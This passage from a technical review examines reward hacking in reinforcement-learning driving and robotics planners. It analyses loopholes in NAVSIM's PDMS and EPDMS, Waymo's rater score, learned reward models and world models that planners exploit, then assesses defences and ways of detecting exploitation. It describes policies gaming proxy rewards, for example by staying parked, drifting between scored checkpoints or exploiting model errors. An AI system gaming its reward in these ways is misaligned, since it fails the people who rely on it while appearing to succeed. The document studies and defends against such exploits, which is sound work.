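where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives path a in scene s, and Ψ is the path's normalised score. One update moves probability from all the below-average paths to the above-average ones.

### What the NAVSIM score adds up

NAVSIM's formula is the Predictive Driver Model Score, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, write as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

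NC stands for no at-fault collisions and DAC for drivable area compliance. Causing a crash or leaving the road sets one of them to zero, which makes the whole score zero. The remaining terms form a weighted average. EP, or ego progress, measures how far the car gets along its route. TTC, or time to collision, checks that the car keeps a safe time margin from other vehicles. C, or comfort, is lower when a plan accelerates or turns too sharply.

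A car that stands still in an empty lane makes no progress but gets full marks for everything else, so it scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12 = 7/12, or about 0.58. A car that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision test scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12, which is also 7/12, so a planner that maximises this score ranks the two equally.

Li and colleagues describe "full progress" in two incompatible ways, as closeness to the human driver's path and as progress along the route of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. The published results fit the second description. Human drivers average 87.5 out of 100 on progress in a table in *HAD* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which would be strange if they were being compared with their own paths, and PDM-Closed scores exactly 100 in Li and colleagues' tests. PDM-Closed also plans from the true positions of everything around it, which no camera-based car has.

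So a planner can score higher than people on progress by driving less like them. In Yao and colleagues' comparison on the newer version of NAVSIM, EvaDrive, a planner trained with reinforcement learning, scores 96.6 on progress, against 87.4 for human drivers. It scores 55.9 on extended comfort, a measure of smoothness, against 90.1 for the humans.

That measure is part of the Extended PDMS, or EPDMS. Under the original PDMS, a car could run a red light or use the oncoming lane without losing points, provided it didn't hit anything. EPDMS adds traffic light compliance and driving direction compliance as multipliers, so either offence lowers the whole score. It also adds lane keeping and extended comfort to the weighted average. Extended comfort compares successive plans, because a car that switches between two smooth paths several times a second still gives its passengers a rough ride. Progress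 remains part of the average rather than a multiplier, so a stationary car still keeps many of its points.

### Flaws that follow from the formula

Some weaknesses are visible in the PDMS formula itself, whether or not any policy has exploited them. Chen and colleagues describe a fork where the navigation instruction is to merge right. A car that continues straight, safely and legally, still gets a high PDMS despite taking the wrong road.

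The proposed fix for wrong turns adds two terms to the weighted average, command following and legality, each with a weight of 2, so the divisor rises from 12 to 16. Command following depends on the sideways distance between the end of the planned path and the end of the human's path, and legality covers red lights and solid lines. A car that stands still on a straight road gets full marks on both, because its path ends in line with the human's and it breaks no traffic rule. The fix therefore makes standing still more attractive, raising its score from 7/12 (about 0.58) to 11/16 (about 0.69).

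Sheng and colleagues add a bonus that could make the wrong-road problem worse. Their system also predicts future camera images, and a plan earns extra reward when those predictions are uncertain, provided its PDMS is above a threshold. This is the reverse of an uncertainty penalty. The threshold limits the risk, because rules compute the PDMS and errors in the image model can't inflate it. But in 1,000 straight-road scenes, changing the car's direction earned an average bonus of 0.29, while changing its speed earned only 0.04. A policy could therefore collect the bonus by leaving the route wherever PDMS doesn't penalise that. Sheng and colleagues report no such behaviour, and the bonus raised the average PDMS only from 90.19 to 90.36.

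In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, first released in 2021, before these benchmarks, Knox and colleagues applied eight sanity checks to published reward functions and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check is to calculate how often a car would have to crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Under PDMS, parking earns 7/12 for certain, and a plan that gets full marks unless it causes a crash earns 1 − p on average, where p is the probability of that crash within the next four seconds. A planner that maximises the expected score should therefore drive unless p exceeds 5/12, or about 42%. Tolerating that much risk may be harmless in a benchmark that only ranks planners, but it is alarming in a reward.

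The opposite mistake is to reward only safety. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) includes two baselines whose only reward is a penalty for collisions. No policy can score higher under that reward than one that stays parked. DriveMind's own reward has a term that multiplies speed regulation by lane centring, heading and stability, so a car that stands still when it should be moving earns nothing from that term. PDMS instead puts progress in an average, where high scores on the other terms can make up for low progress.

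### What policies did with the scores

Pan and colleagues reported in 2022 that the more capable policies were often the ones that exploited a faulty reward. The blocked on-ramps described earlier came from their traffic simulator, where the exploit emerged during training. Small networks let the cars merge, while larger ones learned to block them.

The recent results are less dramatic. Li and colleagues trained ZTRS with different parts of EPDMS as the reward and measured what each policy did on ordinary NAVSIM scenes:

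| Reward | No at-fault collisions | Progress | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety terms only | 98.6 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

The safety-only policy made about a quarter less progress and gained 0.2 points on collisions. Of the measurements here, this is the closest to a test of the claim that safety-only rewards stop cars from moving, and under this policy the car drove slowly but still moved.

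With EPDMS as the reward and no further correction, extended comfort was also low, at 53.8, and Li and colleagues report serious oscillation between plans. Many paths have nearly the same score, so a tiny change in the image can make the policy switch from one to another. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward whenever a plan conflicted with the previous one raised extended comfort to 77.2. The same kind of network trained to copy human drivers scored 80.5 without this penalty, and had a slightly higher EPDMS (86.2 against 85.3).

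On Navhard, a set of rare and dangerous scenes, the smallest version of ZTRS scored 39.9, compared with 27.5 for DiffusionDrive, which learns from human drivers. In the test's second stage, which uses synthetic scenes, ZTRS avoided at-fault collisions more often (91.8 against 80.1) but made much less progress (54.6 against 85.9). This could be sensible caution, or ZTRS could have learned to drive slowly because that earns safety points.

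Closed-loop evaluation should help to show whether ZTRS has learned to exploit open-loop rewards. HUGSIM, a simulator where the car's actions determine what it sees next, multiplies its score by the share of the route completed, so a parked car scores zero. In their table, Li and colleagues report 32.9 for ZTRS and 28.2 for its imitation-trained counterpart, and they conclude that ZTRS is not learning to "hack" open-loop rewards. Their text, however, gives 28.9 for ZTRS, the same figure that Yao and colleagues list for the public scenes alone, where the counterpart scores 28.6. ZTRS completes more of its routes than the counterpart in both comparisons, so it isn't merely driving slowly, but its lead in the overall score may be very small.

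### Waymo's rater score

Waymo's benchmark for end-to-end driving replaces most of these rules with human judgement. People rate up to three possible paths in each scene, and the *rater feedback score* depends on how closely the planner's path matches them. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out two ways a policy could exploit this score. The score is based on the car's position at only 3 and 5 seconds, so a path can drift in between. It also uses the best match among the rated paths, so a policy can learn to fit whichever highly rated path is easiest to reproduce. They anticipate both problems from the score's definition and don't report how often a policy drifted.

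Their training reward checks the position at every second from 1 to 5. It also replaces the best match with a weighted average. At each checkpoint the score is

Σₚ wₚ × yₚ × dₚ, where wₚ = exp(τyₚ) / Σ exp(τy)

Here yₚ is the rating of path p, and dₚ falls from 1 towards 0 as the planned position moves away from that path. The temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favour the highest rating. Suppose a scene has two well-separated paths rated 9 and 7. Under the original rule, following the first earns 9 and following the second earns 7. With τ = 0.3 they earn about 5.8 and 2.5, so choosing the second path gives up much more reward. The policy can't change the weights, because they depend only on the ratings.

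Averaging may create another loophole, though. For example, two paths, both rated 8, might pass a parked van on the left and on the right. Following either one earns 4 under the new rule. A path between them that hits the van earns 4.8 if it is close enough to each for d to be 0.6. The original rule would give 8 for either good path and 4.8 for the bad one. This example is invented and needs two rated paths close together, but an optimiser would find this sort of flaw.

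Lu and colleagues trained on 338 scenes and tested on another 100 with Waymo's original score. Before reinforcement learning the policy scored 7.70. The table gives the best test score that each reward produced:

| Training reward | Best test score |
|---|---|
| Original | 7.99 |
| Denser checkpoints only | 7.97 |
| Soft averaging only, τ = 1 | 8.15 |
| Both, τ = 1 | 8.13 |
| Both, τ = 0.3 | 8.21 |
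| Both, plain average of the rated paths | 7.83 |

Soft averaging improved the test score, but scoring the path at more points in time did not. The test score still covers only 3 and 5 seconds, so detecting any reduction in drift would require measuring the paths at the other seconds. The results are also slightly optimistic because Lu and colleagues chose each run's best model checkpoint on the same 100 scenes used for testing, and differences of a few hundredths mean little.

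One run by Lu and colleagues went visibly wrong even with the repaired reward. The main method samples 16 paths per scene, two for each of eight manoeuvres such as turning left or braking. In the failed variant, all 16 paths followed the single manoeuvre that a classifier predicted. The score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.16, while the test score fell from its peak of 7.86. Lu and colleagues call this the standard signature of reward hacking. I would call it overfitting, since both numbers are the same rater score on different scenes.

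The main run shows some of this too. If the published average weights all 438 scenes equally, the score on the training scenes rose by about 1.5 points, from 7.27 to 8.76, while the test score rose by only 0.5.

### Learned scores against computed ones

Computing PDMS requires labelled vehicles and road boundaries, which most driving footage lacks. Chen and colleagues therefore trained DriveReward-1B, a small vision-language model that grades a proposed path from the front camera image. On their own benchmark, its accuracy was 80.6% for collisions and 81.2% for drivable area. It reached 97.6% for legality, but that result is less impressive because another vision-language model supplied the labels and few of the paths broke a rule.

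They then trained driving policies with the learned score, with the computed PDMS, and with the computed PDMS plus the model's grades for command following and legality. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in a driving simulator, and DriveReward-1B had no training on it:

| Policy and measure | Before | Learned PDMS | Computed PDMS | Computed PDMS with added terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-billion-parameter policy, NAVSIM PDMS | 80.8 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
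| 8-billion-parameter policy, NAVSIM PDMS | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| 8-billion-parameter policy, Bench2Drive driving score | 40.2 | 51.4 | 55.0 | 57.1 |
| 8-billion-parameter policy, Bench2Drive comfort | 42.9 | 19.2 | 14.8 | 11.4 |

The learned reward gives about half the gain of the computed reward on NAVSIM and three quarters on Bench2Drive. The Bench2Drive comparison is fairer because the computed reward is also the evaluation metric on NAVSIM.

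Comfort fell sharply in closed loop, and it fell most under the rewards that improved the driving score most. Chen and colleagues don't explain this. A likely reason is that nearly every path in their NAVSIM data gets full marks for comfort. If the same is true of the paths that the policy samples during training, the comfort term adds the same amount to each of them, and the policy learns nothing from it. This isn't reward hacking in the strict sense, because the cars did drive better overall.

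DriveReward-1B can also choose between finished plans. When it chose among four plans from another driving model, it raised the average PDMS from 90.3 to 90.5, while always choosing the best plan would have raised it to 93.0. The progress score rose from 84.4 to 87.1, but the time-to-collision score fell from 95.2 to 94.1 and the collision score from 98.4 to 98.0. Its choices were on average faster and slightly more dangerous, and the PDMS formula lets gains in progress offset such losses in safety.

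### Splitting the score

Yao and colleagues argue that a single combined reward is too coarse and can lead to hacking. Their planner, HAD, has a separate output for each sub-score. It normalises each sub-score within a group of 25 similar paths, as GRPO does with a whole reward, before combining the results with fixed weights. This keeps information that is lost when sub-scores are multiplied together. If all 25 paths leave the road, they all have a PDMS of zero, so the policy can't learn from it which path is the least bad. The separate scores still show which paths keep their distance from other cars.

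The split raised EPDMS modestly, from 87.8 to 88.6. Extended comfort rose from 84.5 to 86.2, and progress fell from 88.1 to 87.4. These results don't show that the policy with the combined reward had been hacking it. Rewarding only closeness to the human driver's path failed more clearly. That policy made slightly more progress (88.7) than any other in the comparison, but scored 3.9 on extended comfort and 62.6 on EPDMS.

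HAD also saves computation by giving each new path the stored score of the most similar of 8,192 reference paths, instead of simulating it. This cuts training from 64.4 hours to 13.6, but the reward now only approximates the simulated score, which is itself a proxy for good driving. A path that clips a parked car could receive the score of a similar path that just misses it, and a policy might learn to favour such paths.

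The number of candidate paths can greatly affect the score. After training with 50 refined candidates per scene, HAD scored an EPDMS of 88.5 when it chose among 50 candidates and 88.6 when it chose among 98 around the same two starting paths. When it was both trained and used with 500 candidates around 20 starting paths, its EPDMS fell to 79.8. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of learning in a large space, but we would also expect a drop from the optimizer's curse.

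ZTRS provides a cleaner test, because Li and colleagues trained a network on all 16,384 paths and halved the list only when the planner had to choose one. On ordinary scenes, the shorter list lowered EPDMS from 86.2 to 84.3 for their larger network. On Navhard's synthetic scenes, which differ from the training data, it raised the score from 50.5 to 59.9. The extra paths help when the network's predictions are good, but mostly give the planner more mistakes to choose from when the predictions are poor.

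## Defences that limit what the planner can search

Giving ZTRS a shorter list of paths improved its score on unfamiliar scenes. Several other defences also leave the designer's cost or reward mostly unchanged and restrict the optimisation instead. For example, they may limit how far ahead the planner predicts, require a plan to satisfy several models, or limit how far a plan can depart from recorded behaviour.

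### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), the algorithm to which MOPO later added an uncertainty penalty. The robot acts in the real environment, and the program stores every state it visits and retrains an ensemble of models on the recordings. The program then picks stored states at random, runs the current policy from each for k steps in the model, and trains the policy on these short rollouts. The model therefore only has to predict k steps ahead, even when the task lasts 1,000 steps.

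The best value of k depends on two errors. Let P be the largest difference between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let M be the model's error on the states that the new policy visits, and R the largest possible reward. Janner and colleagues prove that the new policy's true return falls short of its return under this scheme by at most an amount that simplifies to

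2R × [ γᵏP / (1 − γ)² + kM / (1 − γ) ]

As the rollout length k grows, the P term shrinks because longer rollouts show more of what the new policy leads to, but the M term grows because model errors build up. Going from k to k + 1 steps tightens the bound only if γᵏP is greater than M. At γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the model's error is half the change in policy, and 11 steps if it is 90% of that change. If M exceeds P, the bound is tightest without the model.

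A strict worst-case analysis always reaches that last conclusion because, without an assumption about how the model generalises, M could be as large as the error on the old data plus 2P, which is always more than P. The case for using the model is therefore empirical. Janner and colleagues found that, as the policy moved away from the data, the error grew more slowly for models trained on more data.

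On a simulated four-legged ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, a standard model-free algorithm, did after 3 million. On Hopper, the best schedule increased the rollout length from 1 step to 15 during training, but keeping it at 1 preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, even though the model was accurate enough to produce them, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. The trained Hopper policy's predicted and real returns agreed closely. Across the tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns, whereas exploitation would produce overestimates. MBPO also uses an ensemble and keeps collecting real data, so these results can't be attributed to short rollouts alone.

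The safe-horizon theorem limits how far ahead the planner counts rewards, whereas MBPO limits only how far the model predicts. A value network must then estimate the rewards after step k, which leads to the edge-of-reach problem when the data are fixed. MBPO also uses the same k for states with plenty of data and states with little. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO to adapt the rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable, so this defence again depends on how good an uncertainty estimate is.

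### Plans that have to work in several models

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced PETS, which searches for a new plan at every step. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) explains the method clearly. Each network in an ensemble predicts a probability distribution over next states. For every candidate action sequence, PETS simulates many random futures through these networks, adds up the reward in each, and scores the sequence by the average. On the half-cheetah, it needed 8 times fewer samples than SAC and 125 times fewer than PPO. This result measures learning speed and doesn't isolate the effect on exploitation. Janner and colleagues found that PETS had trouble with more complex robots such as the ant.

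In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) observed exploitation directly when they trained a swimming robot's policy in a single model. The policy's predicted return rose during each round of training while its real return fell. Their method, ME-TRPO, trains an ensemble whose networks differ only in their starting weights and the order of their examples. At every step of a rollout, a randomly chosen network predicts the next state. After every five policy updates, the program checks the share of networks in which the policy has improved. If that share stays below 70%, the program ends the round and collects new real data. Performance kept improving as the number of networks rose from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on the half-cheetah and the ant.

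Switching networks at every step was important. When Kurutach and colleagues instead used the mean or median of the networks' predictions, the half-cheetah's performance declined late in training. Using one network for a whole rollout also allowed overfitting. A trick that needs the same mistake several steps in a row presumably stops working when a different network predicts the next step, much as extra randomness made the tricks fail in the Doom simulator.

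The main drawback is the amount of computation. On one graphics processor of the time, training took about 10 hours for the swimmer and four and a half days for the ant, and the ensemble took up most of that time. These tasks lasted only 100 or 200 steps, compared with 1,000 in the MBPO experiments.

Neither method actually requires a plan to work in every model. Suppose five models predict these returns for a car, with invented numbers:

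| Plan | Returns in the five models | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 8, 8, 8, 8, 6 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Swerve | 20, 20, 20, 20, −30 | 10 | −30 |

A planner that averages over the five models chooses to swerve. ME-TRPO's 70% rule would also accept a change from merging to swerving, because swerving is better in four of the five models. Only a planner that judges each plan by the model that rates it worst will choose to merge, and it too will swerve if all five models are wrong in the same way.

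### Training the model against the policy

Judging a plan by its worst case is an old idea in robust control. An engineer who doesn't know how heavy a robot arm's load will be considers a range of weights and chooses the controller whose worst performance in that range is best. For a planner with uncertain dynamics, the corresponding problem is

maximise over policies π: the minimum over plausible models T of J(π, T)

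where J(π, T) is the return of policy π in model T. If the real dynamics are among the plausible models, the minimum can't exceed the true return, so the planner is working with a lower bound. The difficulty is to search all the plausible models, when an ensemble contains only a handful.

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) trains a model to be pessimistic. It updates the policy to raise its predicted return and updates the model to lower that return, while keeping the model's predictions close to the recorded transitions. Where the recordings cover an action well, the model can't change much without fitting them worse. Elsewhere, training can push it towards predicting a bad outcome. On the highway, such updates would tend to replace a black image with a crash. This could work even if every network in an ensemble had predicted the same empty road, because the method doesn't rely on disagreement between networks.

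The paper reported state-of-the-art results on standard offline benchmarks in 2022. Given the edge-of-reach experiments, a good benchmark score is only weak evidence that pessimism stopped the policy from exploiting the model. The paper also leaves camera images to future work, so the highway example is still a guess. The designer has to decide how strongly to push the model towards bad outcomes, and pushing too hard would make every unfamiliar action look disastrous. Lin and colleagues make a similar complaint about planning for the worst model in an ensemble.

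Pessimistic dynamics don't correct a bad reward. If the reward gives a car a high score for standing still in an empty lane, standing still will usually score well in the most pessimistic plausible model too, and driving will score less well.

### Generating plans from recorded behaviour

A planner can also generate plans that resemble the recordings instead of searching freely. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) suggests that learned models may be poorly suited to standard trajectory optimisers. Its planner, Diffuser, uses a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from examples, which here are whole trajectories. Diffuser starts with random numbers and removes noise in many small steps until a plausible trajectory remains. It can hold the starting state and the goal fixed throughout, and can push each of these steps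 towards trajectories with a higher predicted reward.

This process is unlikely to produce an erratic sequence of turns that blanks the predicted image, because no recorded trajectory looks like that. The protection weakens as the push towards reward gets stronger, since a strong enough push amounts to unconstrained optimisation.

DiffusionDrive is a driving planner that learns from human drivers and generates paths by diffusion. In Navhard's synthetic scenes, it made far more progress than ZTRS but had at-fault collisions more often. The comparison doesn't isolate the planning method, but one would expect this result from a planner that imitates people, because it learns to keep the car moving but has little to imitate in situations that people rarely recorded.

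Poor recordings limit a planner that stays close to whole recorded trajectories. Prudencio and colleagues explain that offline reinforcement learning is supposed to improve on plain copying by generalising from good behaviour in one place to another, filtering out the bad behaviour in a mixed data set, and joining good parts of different trajectories. A planner restricted in this way gives up some of these advantages. For example, if all the recorded drivers brake late, it treats an early stop as being as unusual as a swerve.

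Filtering for good results is also difficult, because a good result may have been luck. If a driver forces a way into a gap without crashing, the recording scores highly. Diffuser generates future states together with the actions, so guiding it towards high reward could also select futures in which the other cars happen to make way. Henaff and colleagues avoided this problem in highway driving by sampling the traffic's latent variables at random.

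Staying within familiar behaviour does not prevent reward hacking either. When Luo and colleagues trained only a noise selector, the robot could do only what its original policy could have done, yet wrong-object failures came to dominate in one run.

### Limiting the states a policy visits

KL regularisation usually compares the actions that two policies choose in each state, but small differences in actions can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose a car on a slip road waits with a probability of 0.9 at each step and otherwise moves off, so it waits ten steps on average. If a new policy raises the probability of waiting to 0.999, the average wait becomes 1,000 steps, yet the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is only about 0.1 per step.

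Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in a policy's *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of its time that it spends in each state-action pair. If the new policy's shares are μ and the base policy's are μ₀, the penalty uses the chi-squared divergence

χ² = Σ μ² / μ₀ − 1

A short calculation shows where it comes from. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and scale both rewards to have a standard deviation of 1. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. When the policy changes, the average error can increase by at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So

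true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ] / r

An increase in the proxy is trustworthy if it exceeds the penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's weight in the original units as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation and r is its correlation with the true reward. The weight is zero for a perfect proxy, which has r = 1.

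Dividing by μ₀ makes the penalty large when a new policy spends much more time in states that the base policy rarely visits. Suppose cars spend 0.1% of their time stopped on a ramp under the base policy and 50% under a new one. Then χ² is about 249, and at r = 0.8 the proxy would have to improve by 9.5 standard deviations to justify the change. The penalty is much smaller for failures that are already common. Doubling a failure that takes up 14% of the base policy's time gives a χ² of 0.16 and a penalty of 0.24 standard deviations. Opening the wrong drawer was already a common failure, so this defence would probably have done little to stop it.

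In their experiments, the occupancy penalty led to a higher true return than a penalty on actions in every environment. In some environments, they found it hard to tune the action penalty to prevent hacking while still letting the policy improve much on the base policy. These experiments used faulty rewards in simulators with fixed dynamics. If the rollouts came from a learned model, the model's errors would also distort the estimate of which states the policy visits.

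Visits to every state can't be counted when the states are continuous, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and compute the divergence from its output. This adds training time and gives the policy another learned network to exploit. Calculating the right weight also requires r, and therefore the true reward.

### Adversarial plans in latent models

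Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, argue that planning with a latent world model is similar to optimising an image to fool a classifier. They optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99, although it looked like nothing recognisable. The planner encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to that encoding. A plan is *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it actually fails.

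Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, studied planners that follow gradients through a learned world model. They used DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a frozen image encoder would compute from future camera images. In a simulated maze, gradient steps steadily reduced the predicted distance to the goal but not the distance in the simulator.

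Planners that use gradients are good at finding adversarial plans because they change every action at once, each in the direction that most improves the prediction. If a plan has 50 numbers and a small change to any one of them improves the prediction slightly, changing them all improves it by about 50 times as much. Random changes of the same size partly cancel out, so together they typically shift the prediction by only about seven times as much as one change, the square root of 50. Training also doesn't specifically make the model's gradients accurate, since it only penalises errors in the predicted next state. Kurutach and colleagues made the same objection to training policies through a model's gradients, and they got better policies by using the model only as a simulator.

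The obvious repair is to fine-tune the model on the planner's own sequences. Agrawal and colleagues planned with gradients, ran the plans in the true simulator, and trained the model on what really happened. They compared this with *adversarial fine-tuning*, which needs no simulator. For each recorded transition, the program calculates which small changes to the latent state and the action would most increase the model's error. It applies those changes and trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway. The table gives success rates in per cent over 50 trials per task. The last column shows the cross-entropy method (CEM), a planner that samples action sequences and uses no gradients:

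| Task | Gradients, original model | Gradients, fine-tuned on the planner's sequences | Gradients, adversarial fine-tuning | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Point maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Two rooms with a door | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Two-joint arm | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Training on the planner's own sequences helped in the maze but, surprisingly, had no effect in the other two tasks, even though patching with real data had removed the visible faults from the humanoid's simulator. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not the main problem. They plotted the predicted cost for many variations of one plan and found that the original model's cost surface was full of local dips, where a gradient planner can get stuck. Adversarial fine-tuning smoothed the surface, while training on the planner's sequences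 hardly changed it. However, they fine-tuned for only one pass through the new data, so longer training on those sequences might have helped more.

Adversarial fine-tuning requires about twice as many gradient calculations as ordinary training, but gradient planning then took about a tenth of the time CEM needed. The method deliberately makes the model less sensitive to small changes, even though a slightly different action really does lead to a slightly different state. Perturbing the latent state too strongly made planning much worse. Agrawal and colleagues haven't tested the method on a physical robot.

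*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) changes the planner instead. The planner optimises the intermediate states in parallel, without forcing them to obey the model exactly at every step, and adds noise to escape local minima. This should help it reach a lower predicted cost, but it doesn't protect against wrong predictions.

### Longer searches that lose good plans

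Avoiding gradients does not always prevent cost hacking. Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap between predicted and real cost for CEM, which doesn't use gradients, but Tian and colleagues found that its plans could get worse with more optimization. Their version of CEM samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples 300 more from a distribution fitted to those, and repeats this 30 times. They ran the current plan in the simulator after every round. In the task with two rooms and a door, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

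In seven of the 13 tested combinations of model, task and sampling planner, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The two papers are consistent because Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap in the point maze, where CEM lost none of the 50 problems in the later tests either.

The two-room failures had a specific cause. In the training data, the stored positions show the agent moving half as far as it does in the images, so the model underestimates how much an action changes the position. The planner took advantage of this with actions that were too large. The table compares several remedies by the success rate of the final plan, in per cent:

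| Remedy | Two rooms | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 64 |
| Keeping actions within the recorded range | 52 | 61 |
| Stopping the search early | 56 | 68 |
| Penalising ensemble disagreement | 61 | not reported |
| Round-trip check | 76 | 79 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected positions | 82 | not applicable |

Limiting the size of each action helped in the two rooms, where the exploit used oversized actions. It didn't help with the cube, because the adversarial plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. Fine-tuning on corrected data worked best but required someone to find the error first.

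The *round-trip check* uses a small inverse network that estimates the action taken between two consecutive states. Tian and colleagues train it on real recordings and apply it to the predicted states. The check penalises a plan if the estimated actions differ from the planned ones. The planners' models predict one state for every five actions, and many combinations of five actions lead to the same state, so the check compares only their sums. The check increased planning time by at most 3.1%.

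The check is also a learned network, so more search can find plans that exploit its errors too. Doubling the number of search rounds lowered success with the check in the two rooms from 76% to 65%. The check brought no significant gain for planners that seldom lost good plans, and in one block-pushing test success fell from 67% to 52%. It also can't detect a wrong prediction that is consistent with the planned actions, such as a cube that sticks to the gripper when the arm moves exactly as planned.

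Replanning hides much of the difference the check makes. In the two rooms, when CEM could stop each search after ten rounds and make a second plan, it succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. But a second plan doesn't help after a mistake that can't be undone, such as a robot dropping a glass.

### Checks that can veto a plan

A designer can also enforce a limit outside the learned objective, using a separate program that rejects any finished plan that breaks a rule, however good its score. For a car, the program could compute the planned path with exact kinematics, extrapolate the motion of every detected road user, and reject any path that comes too close to one of them. If the program rejects every path, the car brakes.

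A typical rule compares the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance

v × t + v² / 2b

where v is the car's speed, t the delay before it brakes and b its deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 43 metres. The rule would reject a plan to hold that speed towards a stationary lorry 40 metres away. Unlike a penalty, the rule can't lose to a large predicted reward.

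The check has to use the lorry's position as measured by the sensors. If it used the planner's predicted images instead, a plan that produced a black image would pass, because the image would show no obstacles. Wang and colleagues say that learned world models can be used to filter candidate actions and verify outcomes, but a learned filter helps only where its mistakes differ from the planner's.

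A check that reads the sensors is only as good as the perception software. If the detector misses a cyclist, the rule can't reject a path through the cyclist. The planner often uses the same detector, in which case it also treats the path as clear and favours it, so it tends to choose plans where the check fails. Some learned models still have difficulty judging collisions from a camera. A veto based on DriveReward-1B, for instance, would have been wrong about nearly one path in five on its designers' own benchmark.

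Strict rules can also block good behaviour. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, a rule against moving any unnamed object by more than a millimetre would have rejected most of the starting policy's successful attempts. A collision rule can also fail to block bad behaviour, since a car that stays parked satisfies it.

### Assumptions and remaining exploits

Most of these defences address errors in the dynamics model and leave a faulty reward untouched. The occupancy penalty is the main exception.

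| Defence | What it assumes | Data it needs | Exploits it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rollouts from real states | The model is accurate for a few steps and the value network is right about the rest | Real experience, which MBPO keeps collecting | Inflated values at the ends of rollouts; a wrong reward |
| Several models | The networks make different mistakes | Recordings, with new ones after each round in ME-TRPO | Mistakes that most of the networks share; a wrong reward |
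| Model trained against the policy | The real dynamics are among the models that training can reach | Fixed recordings | A wrong reward, including one that favours standing still |
| Plans generated from recorded behaviour | The recordings contain good behaviour for the situation | Recordings of competent behaviour | Failures that occur in the recordings; plans that rely on luck |
| Occupancy penalty | The proxy tracks the true reward under the base policy | Rollouts from the base policy and an estimate of the correlation | Failures that are already common; errors in the discriminator |
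| Adversarial fine-tuning | Small changes to a state or action barely alter the result | The model's original recordings | Errors larger than the perturbations cover; a wrong goal |
| Round-trip check | Predicted states reveal the actions that led to them | The model's original recordings | Wrong predictions that match the planned actions |
| Rule-based veto | Perception detects everything the rules refer to | Live sensor data | Objects that perception misses; harm that no rule mentions |

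## How exploitation is detected

Every defence leaves some exploits open, so a developer still has to check whether a policy has found one. The two numbers that training already produces, the model's prediction error and the policy's predicted reward, are not enough to tell. Predicted reward rises both when a policy learns something useful and when it exploits the model. On the highway, the policy that never finished the road had the lower predicted cost. Prediction error is measured on recorded data and may be only weakly related to how well a planner performs.

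### Accurate models that control badly

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how closely accuracy and control go together. Using PETS, they trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah. They scored each model by its log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the recorded next states. Then they let a planner use the model and averaged the reward over ten trials. The table shows the correlation between likelihood and reward:

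| Recordings used to measure likelihood | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert behaviour | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| States that PETS visited while learning | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole range of states | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even at the highest correlation, 0.59, likelihood accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. The researchers call this problem *objective mismatch*, because training optimizes the model for likelihood while the planner optimizes for reward.

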